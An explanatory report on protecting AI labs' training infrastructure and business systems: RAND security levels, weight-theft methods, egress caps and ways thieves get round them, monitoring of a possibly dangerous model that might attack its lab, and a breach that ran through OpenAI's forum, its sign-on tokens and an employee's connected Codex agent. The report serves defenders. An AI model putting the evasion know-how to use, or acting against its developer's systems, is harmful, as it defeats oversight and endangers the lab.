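# Securing the business systems and the training infrastructure of AI labs

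## The systems of an AI lab and what an attacker can take from each

An AI lab, meaning a company that develops large AI models, runs two kinds of computer system. Its core training infrastructure (the core) consists of the clusters of specialised chips on which it trains models, the storage for the finished models and the research networks around them. Its peripheral operational systems (the periphery) are those found at most software firms, such as email and chat, payroll, a sales database, a payments page, a help desk and a staff login system. The lab buys or rents most of this software. The serving fleet sits between the core and the periphery, and consists of the machines that hold a copy of each released model and answer customers' requests.

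A break-in can do serious damage even if the system is peripheral to the lab's main work. The service that checks employees' logins, for example, doesn't train or store models, but an intruder who controls it can impersonate anyone in the company. A lab's security staff therefore need to know what each system holds and what an intruder can reach from it.

### What an attacker might want

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Besides the weights, a thief needs only machines to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the developers fix before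 training starts. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, added that a thief can remove the safety training that the developer put in before release. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, which makes the copying easier to notice or block.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A valuable insight may fit in a few lines of code or a remark at a party. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares the value of stolen insights and stolen weights. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. An insight is of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every model they train afterwards.

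Source code contains many of these insights, the programs that run the training and, too often, passwords that someone forgot to remove. RAND's 2024 study did not cover the secrecy of source code and architecture, so its benchmarks are at best an indirect guide to how secure a lab's code is.

An attacker with an employee's login can query an unreleased model without copying any files, and a rival who collects enough of the answers can train a model on them. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit industry task force, includes a model's outputs among a lab's critical assets. It also includes the model's inputs, because someone who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden weakness in the model. Tampering can do harm even if nothing is stolen. In her talk, Thiergart worried about hard-to-detect sabotage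 that gradually degrades a model's performance and uses up the developer's resources.

The remaining assets are customer data and money, which any online business could lose. At an AI lab, the customer data includes conversations and uploaded files, and the money includes prepaid credit that customers spend on using the models.

### From the clusters outwards

The training clusters and weight storage hold the weights, the unfinished versions saved during training, and the training data. Researchers and the engineers who maintain the machines have access to them, as do some of the cloud company's staff if the lab rents its machines. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens; others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Part of the difficulty is that weights are used in several places. RAND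 considered five settings in which they need protection: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. According to Thiergart, some weights were still on researchers' laptops in May 2025.

Research networks hold the source code, the experiments and their results. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) described research environments built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with a login system based on Entra ID, a Microsoft product that many ordinary companies also use. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that an internal OpenAI tool gave researchers only the permissions they needed, for a limited time. AI models now write and run code on research networks too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical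 capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code from a model.

The serving fleet is the hardest system to place. It holds full copies of the released weights, so it belongs with the core, but it also has to exchange text with every customer who has an account, and a lab can't disconnect it without halting sales. RAND assumed that commercial models need to be online nearly all the time, and noted that this limits how far a lab can isolate them. In the strictest set-up RAND described, weights sit on a network with no link to the outside world, "except for production use", and RAND added that serving customers at that level of protection would take further research. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves the same problem open. Its sealed network supports developing and training models and using them inside the company, but customers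 on the internet can't reach it. The draft mainly considers a lab close to automating its own research, whose best models are worth more to it in internal use than as products. Labs may reach that point, but until then they have to guard core assets on the serving fleet without disconnection, the core's strongest defence.

Employees log in through an identity provider, a service that checks who they are. With single sign-on (SSO), one login there gives access to many other services. The identity provider stores the staff accounts and the rules on who may access what. Every employee uses it daily, and a few administrators can change it. Staff laptops hold working copies of code, saved documents and open sessions in other services. A laptop's user can access all of this, and so can any program they install with enough permissions.

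An attacker can take several kinds of information from a lab's office software. Chat and shared documents hold research discussions, and often half the company can search them. The personnel system holds salaries, addresses and reporting lines, which would help a spy decide whom to approach. The sales database holds customers' names and contracts. Each system has its own set of users, which usually includes people who don't need access.

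Payment systems, customer accounts and public websites are designed for outsiders to use. In April 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty for this outer layer, a programme that lets outsiders look for flaws and pays for those they report. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that hackers could examine logins and permissions, payments, plug-ins, data flows to other companies and the API, the interface through which customers' own programs use the models. They found 14 flaws within a day. Most of the first rewards were $200 to $300, though one was $6,500. The programme excluded faults in the models' output, and The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* concluded that OpenAI had left out its most interesting technology and wanted help only with the infrastructure around it.

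Outside vendors hold whatever the lab gives them, and their staff can often read it. OpenAI publishes a list of companies that may process its business customers' data. The version current in August 2026 includes Amazon Web Services and Cerebras for cloud infrastructure, Snowflake for data warehousing, Intercom for customer support, and TaskUs, in the Philippines, for support and content moderation. Snowflake, Intercom and TaskUs already appeared in OpenAI's *Sub processor list April 2025 update* (2025). Some vendors, such as help-desk firms, are peripheral to the lab's systems, but a cloud company may own the machines on which the models run.

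### What an intruder can reach

A recruiter at a lab might let a scheduling app read her email and calendar so that it can book interviews. This permission, called a connector, lasts until somebody revokes it, and the app uses it without asking her again. If attackers break into the company behind the app, they can read her mail through the connector. They can then request a new password for the applicant database, use the reset message in her inbox and log in. Moving from the first system to others in this way is called lateral movement. The blast radius is everything the attackers can reach from their starting point, whether or not they do. Here, that means the mailbox, the calendar, the applicant database and whatever those give access to in turn.

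In August 2026, after a security incident that involved the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. It said it had also designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not by itself give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. This is OpenAI's own account, and the work was unfinished when it was announced. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to the new set-up.

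The table below shows the two properties for a typical lab. The last column would list less for a lab that has separated its systems well.

| System | Class | What it holds | What an intruder can reach from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clusters and weight storage | Core | Weights, unfinished models, training data | Other research machines; every later copy of a model, by tampering |
| Research code and networks | Core | Source code, algorithmic insights, experimental results | Training jobs and, through them, weights |
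| Serving fleet | Between core and periphery | Copies of released weights, customers' requests | Customer data stores; the channel by which new models arrive |
| Identity provider | Periphery | Staff accounts, rules on access | Almost anything that staff can open |
| Staff laptops | Periphery | Code, documents, open sessions | Whatever the owner can open, including research systems |
| Office software | Periphery | Research discussions, personnel files, sales records | Passwords pasted into messages; connected services |
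| Payments and customer accounts | Periphery | Money, credit, customer data | Use of released models at someone else's expense |
| Public websites | Periphery | Little that is secret | Visitors, whom a doctored page can deceive |
| Outside vendors | Mostly periphery | Whatever the lab shares | Any lab system for which the vendor has a login or connector |

If a lab ranked these systems only by their contents, the identity provider would be near the bottom, next to the public website. It moves close to the top when the lab also considers the last column, the access each system gives to others. Weight storage is nearly the reverse case, because an intruder who reaches it has little reason to go anywhere else, and the lab mainly needs to stop them from taking the weights out or altering them. A researcher's laptop scores high for both its contents and the access it gives, while a salesperson's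 should score low on both, provided that the salesperson's login doesn't open any research system.

### The attackers

How many of these systems an intruder can reach depends on who they are. RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Capacity | Scale of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
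|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person of limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; indiscriminate mass attacks | SL1: likely to thwart amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: likely to thwart most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: likely to thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
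| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to thwart most of these agencies' standard operations |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

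The scale measures operations, so one attacker can appear in several rows. A strong hacking group that sends the same crude email to ten thousand companies is running an OC2 operation at most. RAND also promises less for SL5 than for the lower levels. It uses "likely" in the definitions of SL1 to SL4, but only "could plausibly be claimed" in the definition of SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. The task force behind the draft standard wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

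RAND put foreign gangs and resentful employees together in OC3, though they have little in common, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping makes sense for the periphery because a criminal who logs in with a stolen staff account starts with the same access as the employee. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who masquerade as them.

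A lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale from weights to insights, give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Companies do not publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest.

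## How training infrastructure and business systems are each protected

A lab protects its training infrastructure mainly by keeping people, software and outside connections away from it. It can't isolate its business systems in the same way because staff and customers need them all day, so it concentrates on verifying logins reliably, installing updates quickly and spotting intruders early.

### The ways to steal a model's weights

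For its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that would bring a thief closer to a model's weights. RAND included most of them because it found real attacks that had used them. It included a few others, mainly AI-specific methods and some that only intelligence services use, based on what the experts said.

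| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not yet patched |
| Compromising existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a secret way in (a backdoor) in a login product |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the data |
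| AI-specific methods | 5 | Writing a prompt that causes the system to run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving a malicious device in the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a vendor that holds the lab's information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

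Only five of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are specific to AI, so much of the work of protecting model weights is the same as protecting data at a bank. Some of the methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation at each of RAND's five capacity levels was to succeed with each method against an average tech company with SL1 protection. Eight methods scored 1 for every attacker up to criminal gangs and insiders (OC3), and higher for state operations. A lab that plans only for criminals might overlook these methods. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and spies. RAND thought the ratings might understate the danger, because the most advanced state attacks rarely become public.

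A lab can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. If a researcher leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief can take that copy instead of the well-guarded one.

### RAND's measures for each level

RAND next described a benchmark system for each security level, with the measures it considered the minimum. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

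| Level | Protection of the weights | Some of the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs; encryption where practical | Multi-factor login; commercial security products |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a record of all copies; hardware keys for sensitive actions | Outside security reviews; vendor reviews; bug bounty |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices; interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person | A programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
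| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing | Staged attempts to steal the weights; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

The interfaces at SL3 let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. Most research doesn't require the file itself. For example, a researcher who wants to train a model further on new data can send the data to a service that holds the weights, runs the job and returns the results. RAND wants the service's code to be small, to offer only simple kinds of access and to include as little outside code as possible. This setup also partly eases the disagreement over how many people should have access, since a lab could let hundreds of researchers use a model while only a handful can access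 the files.

Requiring approval from more than one person protects against both dishonest employees and stolen logins. A thief with one engineer's password still needs a second engineer's approval or password.

A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. Before sending the decryption key, the lab can demand attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip and software will receive it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technology as a next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

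The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again to SL5 because of zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about. RAND expected capable states to hold many of these at once. Such states might already be able to get through any single barrier, so the lab needs several that don't share the same weakness.

The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND collected these judgements but did not test the measures against real attackers, so its study can't settle the dispute.

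### What the SL5 draft adds

RAND described SL5 mostly as a list of goals. In a March 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues turned part of that list into requirements for buildings, chips and staff. They started with the measures that take years to prepare, because a lab can't shield a building or influence a chip's design at short notice. Their task force wants labs that have made these preparations to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

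The draft places one network inside another. Researchers write code and try out ideas on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet. Inside it are weight enclaves, each in a single building, which contain the machines that work directly with the most sensitive weights. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can open a session there and type in commands, which will frustrate researchers who like to explore a model interactively. AI models that design and run their own experiments do so on confined machines in the outer network.

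The rooms resemble those in which governments handle secret material. They have radio shielding and no wireless devices, and they have windows only if safety rules require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on weights, and one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five levels of staff clearance. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because a company can't vet its employees as thoroughly as a government can. They leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

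The lab treats incoming data similarly, holding it in a separate staging area and screening it for material designed to corrupt a model or trick it into harmful actions. According to the paper, no available screening method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

Labs that train one model across several sites would have the most difficulty. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other over a network, and any transfer too large for the cap on outgoing data must be moved on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make such training infeasible. They suggest carrying each day's updates between sites by hand, but call the idea speculative.

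Existing chips don't meet the draft's requirements either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the host computer's processor, but the draft requires the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host. Commercial chip makers also don't promise to withstand physical attacks. In addition, an intruder might combine several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. To prevent this, the draft suggests either chips that check the sequence of tasks, which researchers demonstrated in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC, or a restricted set of operations that engineers have verified in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes special hardware to protect weights, partly because today's protected areas on chips are not secure enough for the most sensitive national-security uses.

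The draft's acknowledgements list the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind. According to the acknowledgements, being listed doesn't mean endorsing the whole document, and it doesn't commit any lab to building any of it.

### What the labs report about themselves

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) based on how dangerous a model could be. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided them into deployment standards and security standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, quotes the ASL-3 security standard's aim of being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques,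 but not state hackers who devise a new attack for one particular lab. This range is close to RAND's OC3, although levels with the same number on the two scales aren't necessarily equivalent. The review criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it should devote to containment, and no measurable threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's earlier approach as a set of if-then commitments, under which it should introduce stronger protection, including against the theft of weights, if a model became capable enough. According to an unofficial copy of the same announcement, Anthropic now thinks it may be unable to meet the higher levels on its own, and cites RAND's judgement that protection against states is "currently not possible". RAND wrote this only about SL5 and did not rule out SL4, which is also aimed at states.

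Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, provides for a public safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for redacting them and for external review. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These reviews may eventually let outsiders check some of Anthropic's security claims.

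OpenAI has named unreleased weights as the most important thing its research environments protect. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers severe risks from both storing and using models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and requires multi-factor login and approval by several people. *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, also mentions stricter controls on outgoing data. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither specifies how strict the controls are.

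OpenAI gave much more detail in August 2026, when it was developing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ranks how dangerous a model's capabilities are and requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even one the company never plans to release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. A thief could use such a model to carry out serious cyberattacks, and the model itself might attack the lab's systems.

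On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these conditions.

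Eleven days later OpenAI explained how the monitoring worked. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word) it processes and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it watched. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company had restarted a large training run on 28 August under the new requirements, but some smaller experiments remained on hold.

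The delays and the computing bill suggest that OpenAI took the matter seriously, but this is all its own account, and none of the three statements gives a level on RAND's scale. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the 2025 framework for not discussing which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand. It also called for the company to report security incidents, which OpenAI had previously declined to do. In August, however, OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

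The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. These recommendations don't show what protections the company has put in place.

It is reasonable to guess that most leading labs are around SL2 or SL3, but nobody has published an inspection that would confirm it. Thiergart's informal estimate of May 2025, now more than a year old, placed most of them between SL2 and SL3. RAND wrote in its 2026 study of algorithmic insights that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

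### What a cap on outgoing data buys

A model's weights are enormous compared with the text it produces, so a lab can protect the weights with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. When Anthropic brought in ASL-3 protection in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced preliminary egress limits, but it did not give a rate.

The time a thief needs to copy a file out is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. The table also includes a speed in between and the case where the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size.

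| Cap | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 250 GB | Data gone after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 450 GB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 45 GB |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 4.5 GB |

If the lab's staff notice the theft as soon as it starts but need an hour to cut the connection, the thief gets nearly half of a one-terabyte model at the fastest rate in the table and less than half of one per cent at the slowest. The cap only delays the theft, however. Even at the slowest rate, a thief nobody notices has the whole model on the tenth day, and RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders stay hidden for years.

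A lab can do a good deal of work under a tight bandwidth cap. At about six bytes per English word, 10 Mbit/s can carry some 200,000 words per second. That would serve many researchers, though perhaps not a popular public chatbot, and it is far too slow for training across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's written-out reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They note that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where this is false, the lab needs other controls. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

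Thieves can get round a cap on the rate of outgoing data in several ways. They can compress the weights first. If the lab stores each number in 16 bits, rounding it to four makes the file a quarter of the size, though the model gets somewhat worse. They can also split the weights across many connections. Twenty connections limited to 10 Mbit/s each would let a terabyte out in about 11 hours, so the lab has to cap the total, including backups and links to its other data centres. A patient thief might disguise the weights as ordinary output and send them at only a tenth of the permitted rate, which would take about three months but look like normal traffic. The draft therefore combines the cap with a running count of the data that leaves and a search for hidden messages in it. It also requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that the cap still holds if other defences fail.

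None of this stops someone from walking out with a drive in their pocket, so labs also need guards, searches and bans on personal devices. A cap also doesn't protect algorithmic insights, because a 3,000-character page of notes would take 2.4 milliseconds to send at the slowest rate in the table.

### How labs protect their business systems

Sales staff could not do their work if a lab physically isolated its sales database, so the lab protects its business systems with much the same methods as other software companies. RAND advises organisations with modest security budgets to buy established products rather than build their own, because home-made products are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

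The first step is to secure logins. SSO lets the lab enforce its rules in one place and close all of a departing employee's accounts together. RAND includes SSO at SL1 and hardware security keys for sensitive actions at SL2. A hardware key is a small device that proves its owner's identity to a website. It works only at the genuine site's address, so an employee fooled by a fake login page has no code to give away. It doesn't protect against malware that steals a session from the laptop after the employee has logged in.

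Device management is meant to keep such software off the laptop. The lab installs a program on each work computer that checks whether the disk is encrypted, the software is up to date and the screen locks when nobody is using it. The lab can refuse access to computers that fail the check and erase lost ones. Employees' own computers are harder to control. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, where attackers got in through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't updated the program. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore includes strict rules for remote work.

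The lab has much less control over its vendors. It usually can't read the code of its payroll service or decide who works there, so it reviews vendors before it signs a contract. It may send a questionnaire about passwords, backups and staff checks, ask for audit reports, and require the vendor to report break-ins. RAND adds vendor reviews at SL2, and at SL3 it expects the supply chain to be as secure as the lab itself. A small support firm may be unable to meet that standard, in which case the lab has to find another supplier or share less data with the firm.

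The audit reports are usually for SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and vendors' customers often give them more weight than they deserve. SOC 2 is an American system in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as its procedure for removing old accounts. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its auditors check that a company has identified its risks, chosen measures against them, assigned responsibility and reviewed the results. Blockport reports that OpenAI's security controls align with ISO 27001, three related standards for cloud services and privacy, and SOC 2 Type II.

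If a lab promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day, a SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and compare each person's last working day with the date their account closed. If all 25 accounts closed on time, customers have decent evidence that the procedure works. They don't learn whether an intruder could steal a current employee's session, or whether a forgotten test account still gives access to the research network. Auditors don't have to attack the systems, though many companies hire penetration testers separately and show auditors the results. The company also has a large say in what the audit covers. A report on a lab's chatbot service may not include its training clusters, so a customer needs to read the scope before relying on it. A SOC 2 audit doesn't place a company on RAND's security scale or certify that it could withstand a foreign intelligence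 service. Card-industry rules impose further checks on systems that handle payments.

A bug bounty supplies some of the hostile testing that such an audit leaves out. The hackers have a wide range of skills, but they must follow the programme's rules and normally start with no inside access. They are therefore much more likely to find a vulnerability in the payments page than a shared folder that too many employees can open.

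Monitoring is the remaining defence if someone does get in. Security staff collect records from the login system, laptops and cloud services and look for unusual activity, such as one employee logging in from two continents within an hour. This is difficult in business systems because ordinary work often looks unusual too. People travel, buy new phones and download hundreds of files before a meeting. A strange connection in an enclave that runs only approved programs justifies an urgent response, but in the sales department it is probably a new app. The lab also depends on each vendor to supply useful records of what happened inside its service.

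The two sides also differ in how fast they can fix flaws. The vendor of an online office service can update it for every customer overnight, without any work by the lab. Laptops may take days or weeks because their owners put off restarting them. In the core, engineers may have to test and sign an update, then either interrupt a training run or wait for it to finish. Isolation makes this delay less dangerous because an attacker must first get access to the flawed system, whereas anyone on the internet can reach a public login page. RAND cites a database that, by January 2024, listed at least 186 flaws discovered in 2022 that attackers had exploited.

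| | Core training infrastructure | Peripheral operational systems |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Few links to the internet, or none at SL5; the serving fleet is the exception | Websites, payments and logins that anyone can reach |
| Number of users | Selected researchers and engineers; some experts want only tens of people with access to weights | All employees, many vendors' staff and, at the outer edge, millions of customers |
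| Who writes the software | The lab, with outside code and chip makers' software underneath | Mostly vendors |
| Speed of patching | Often slow, because of testing and long training runs | Fast for online services; uneven for laptops |
| Monitoring | Close, with a narrow range of normal activity | Broad, with many false alarms and gaps in vendors' records |
| Assumed attacker | Criminal gangs and insiders at SL3; states at SL4 and SL5 | Mainly opportunists, fraudsters and criminal gangs |

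## Single sign-on and connected accounts

Single sign-on (SSO) makes a lab's logins easier to control, but it also links services that otherwise have little to do with each other. If the lab sets up these links carelessly, an intruder who breaks into a public website can use them to act as an employee in much more valuable systems. In July 2026, a small team of security researchers got from OpenAI's public discussion forum to its internal source code in this way.

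### How one login opens many services

Suppose an employee wants to answer a question on her company's customer forum. Logging in with SSO takes five steps:

1. She clicks the sign-in button, and the forum sends her browser to the company's identity provider.
2. She proves who she is, perhaps with a password and a hardware key. If she has already logged in that day, the provider usually skips this step.
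3. The provider sends her browser back to the forum with a one-time code.
4. The forum's server sends the code to the provider and gets one or more tokens in return.
5. The forum checks the tokens and lets her in.

A token is a short piece of data that works like an admission ticket. The forum accepts the token and never handles the employee's password, so a thief who breaks into the forum can't steal the password there. Many companies, including OpenAI for its forum, use a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC) for this exchange. In an April support thread, *OIDC Error for OpenAI Discourse forum*, Lilly (2026) confirmed that people could log in again after a fault in the forum's OIDC login.

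OpenID Connect has two main kinds of token. An ID token identifies the person who has logged in. An access token lets its holder request data or actions from another service on that person's behalf. Access tokens come from OAuth, an older standard that most connectors also use. Some tokens are only random strings that the service has to look up with the provider, but a typical token contains the following details.

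| Detail | Example | What the receiving service should check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity provider | That it trusts this provider |
| Subject | Employee 4172 | Which account to open |
| Audience | The customer forum | That its own name is here |
| Scope | Read name and email address | That the permission covers the request |
| Expiry | 3 p.m. today | That this time has not passed |
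| Signature | A long number | That the provider signed the token and nobody has altered it |

Most services accept a valid token from whoever presents it, so they can't tell an employee from a thief who has copied her token. Her hardware key doesn't help, because she has already used it to sign in. The damage a thief can do therefore depends mostly on the token's audience and scope. If the token works only on the forum and covers only her name and email address, the thief can impersonate her on the forum and learn her name and email address.

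This protection fails if the identity provider gives the forum's tokens a much wider scope than a forum needs, or if a more valuable service accepts tokens without checking their audience. The valuable service is then only as secure as the weakest website that shares its login. Suppose a company has 20 such services, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during the year. If every service's tokens work everywhere, the chance that an intruder gets into the most valuable one rises from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The true figure would probably be higher, since a forum that accepts files from strangers is easier to attack than most internal systems.

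### From OpenAI's forum to its source code

On 13 September 2026, the security start-up Hacktron AI described how it had broken into OpenAI, and the wider press reported the story on 18 September. The fullest account is its *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a reprint of the original Wall Street Journal report, adds OpenAI's response. OpenAI confirmed two flaws, one in the forum software and one in its own systems.

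The forum runs on Discourse, a commercial product whose maker also hosts the forum for OpenAI. On 23 July the researchers began to study how Discourse handles uploaded pictures, and found that it passed some of them to an outdated third-party image library. The library contained a flaw that its developers had fixed a year earlier without labelling the change as a security fix. Hacktron thinks this may be why Debian, the operating system that supplied the library, had not yet distributed the fix. On the morning of 25 July the researchers used the flaw to take control of the forum's server.

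If OpenAI had kept the forum's logins separate, the researchers could have defaced the site and read its private messages but gone no further. The second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, let them use the forum to take over the ChatGPT accounts of active forum users without the users having to click on anything. One account belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private area on GitHub, a service that stores code and tracks changes to it.

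The researchers then asked the employee's Codex to open a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it takes effect) in OpenAI's main internal repository. The change would have added the team's name and some links to a documentation file. Nobody accepted it, but the pull request proved that the researchers had gained access.

The whole attack took less than 72 hours. Hacktron sent its first report to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July, entered the employee's account that afternoon, and stopped at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the report. That is fast for a change to a login system, but the researchers still had time to finish the attack after sending the report, and a malicious attacker would not have sent one.

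OpenAI told the Journal that it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Discourse told the newspaper that it had fixed its flaw on 25 July, though Hacktron recalls a fix being ready by Monday the 27th. A topic on OpenAI's forum from that Monday announces that the forum "is back!", which suggests it had been offline, but there is no reason in the listing.

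OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In a comment that Hacktron published, OpenAI said that the reward was for the flaw on its own side, and that its bug bounty programme explicitly excludes testing of the forum. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* is therefore only partly right to describe the breach as part of the programme. Hackers who kept to the rules could have reported a suspicion about the login system, but they could not have broken into the forum to prove it. Companies have good reason to exclude systems that a vendor hosts, since the vendor may not have agreed to be attacked. But the exclusion also means that nobody is allowed to test what happens when an intruder crosses from the vendor's system into the company's own.

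The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI models for a two-month campaign that also targeted Slack, Meta and other companies. The OpenAI part took a few days of an agent's time and a few hours of human work. That total is well below the $10,000 limit of RAND's second capacity level, OC2, but it excludes the pay of three skilled researchers, whose experience is closer to that of the professionals RAND had in mind for OC3.

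Hacktron knows of only one target, Shopify, that detected its activity during the campaign, although the team sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. Other companies may have noticed without saying so. Still, a crashing image processor looks like a routine fault, and the staff who maintain a public website may have no reason to tell the security team about it.

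### What the researchers proved and what they could have reached

The reports describe the same main path but differ on how much the researchers saw. The table separates what the researchers did from what they could have done.

| System | What happened | Who supports this |
|---|---|---|
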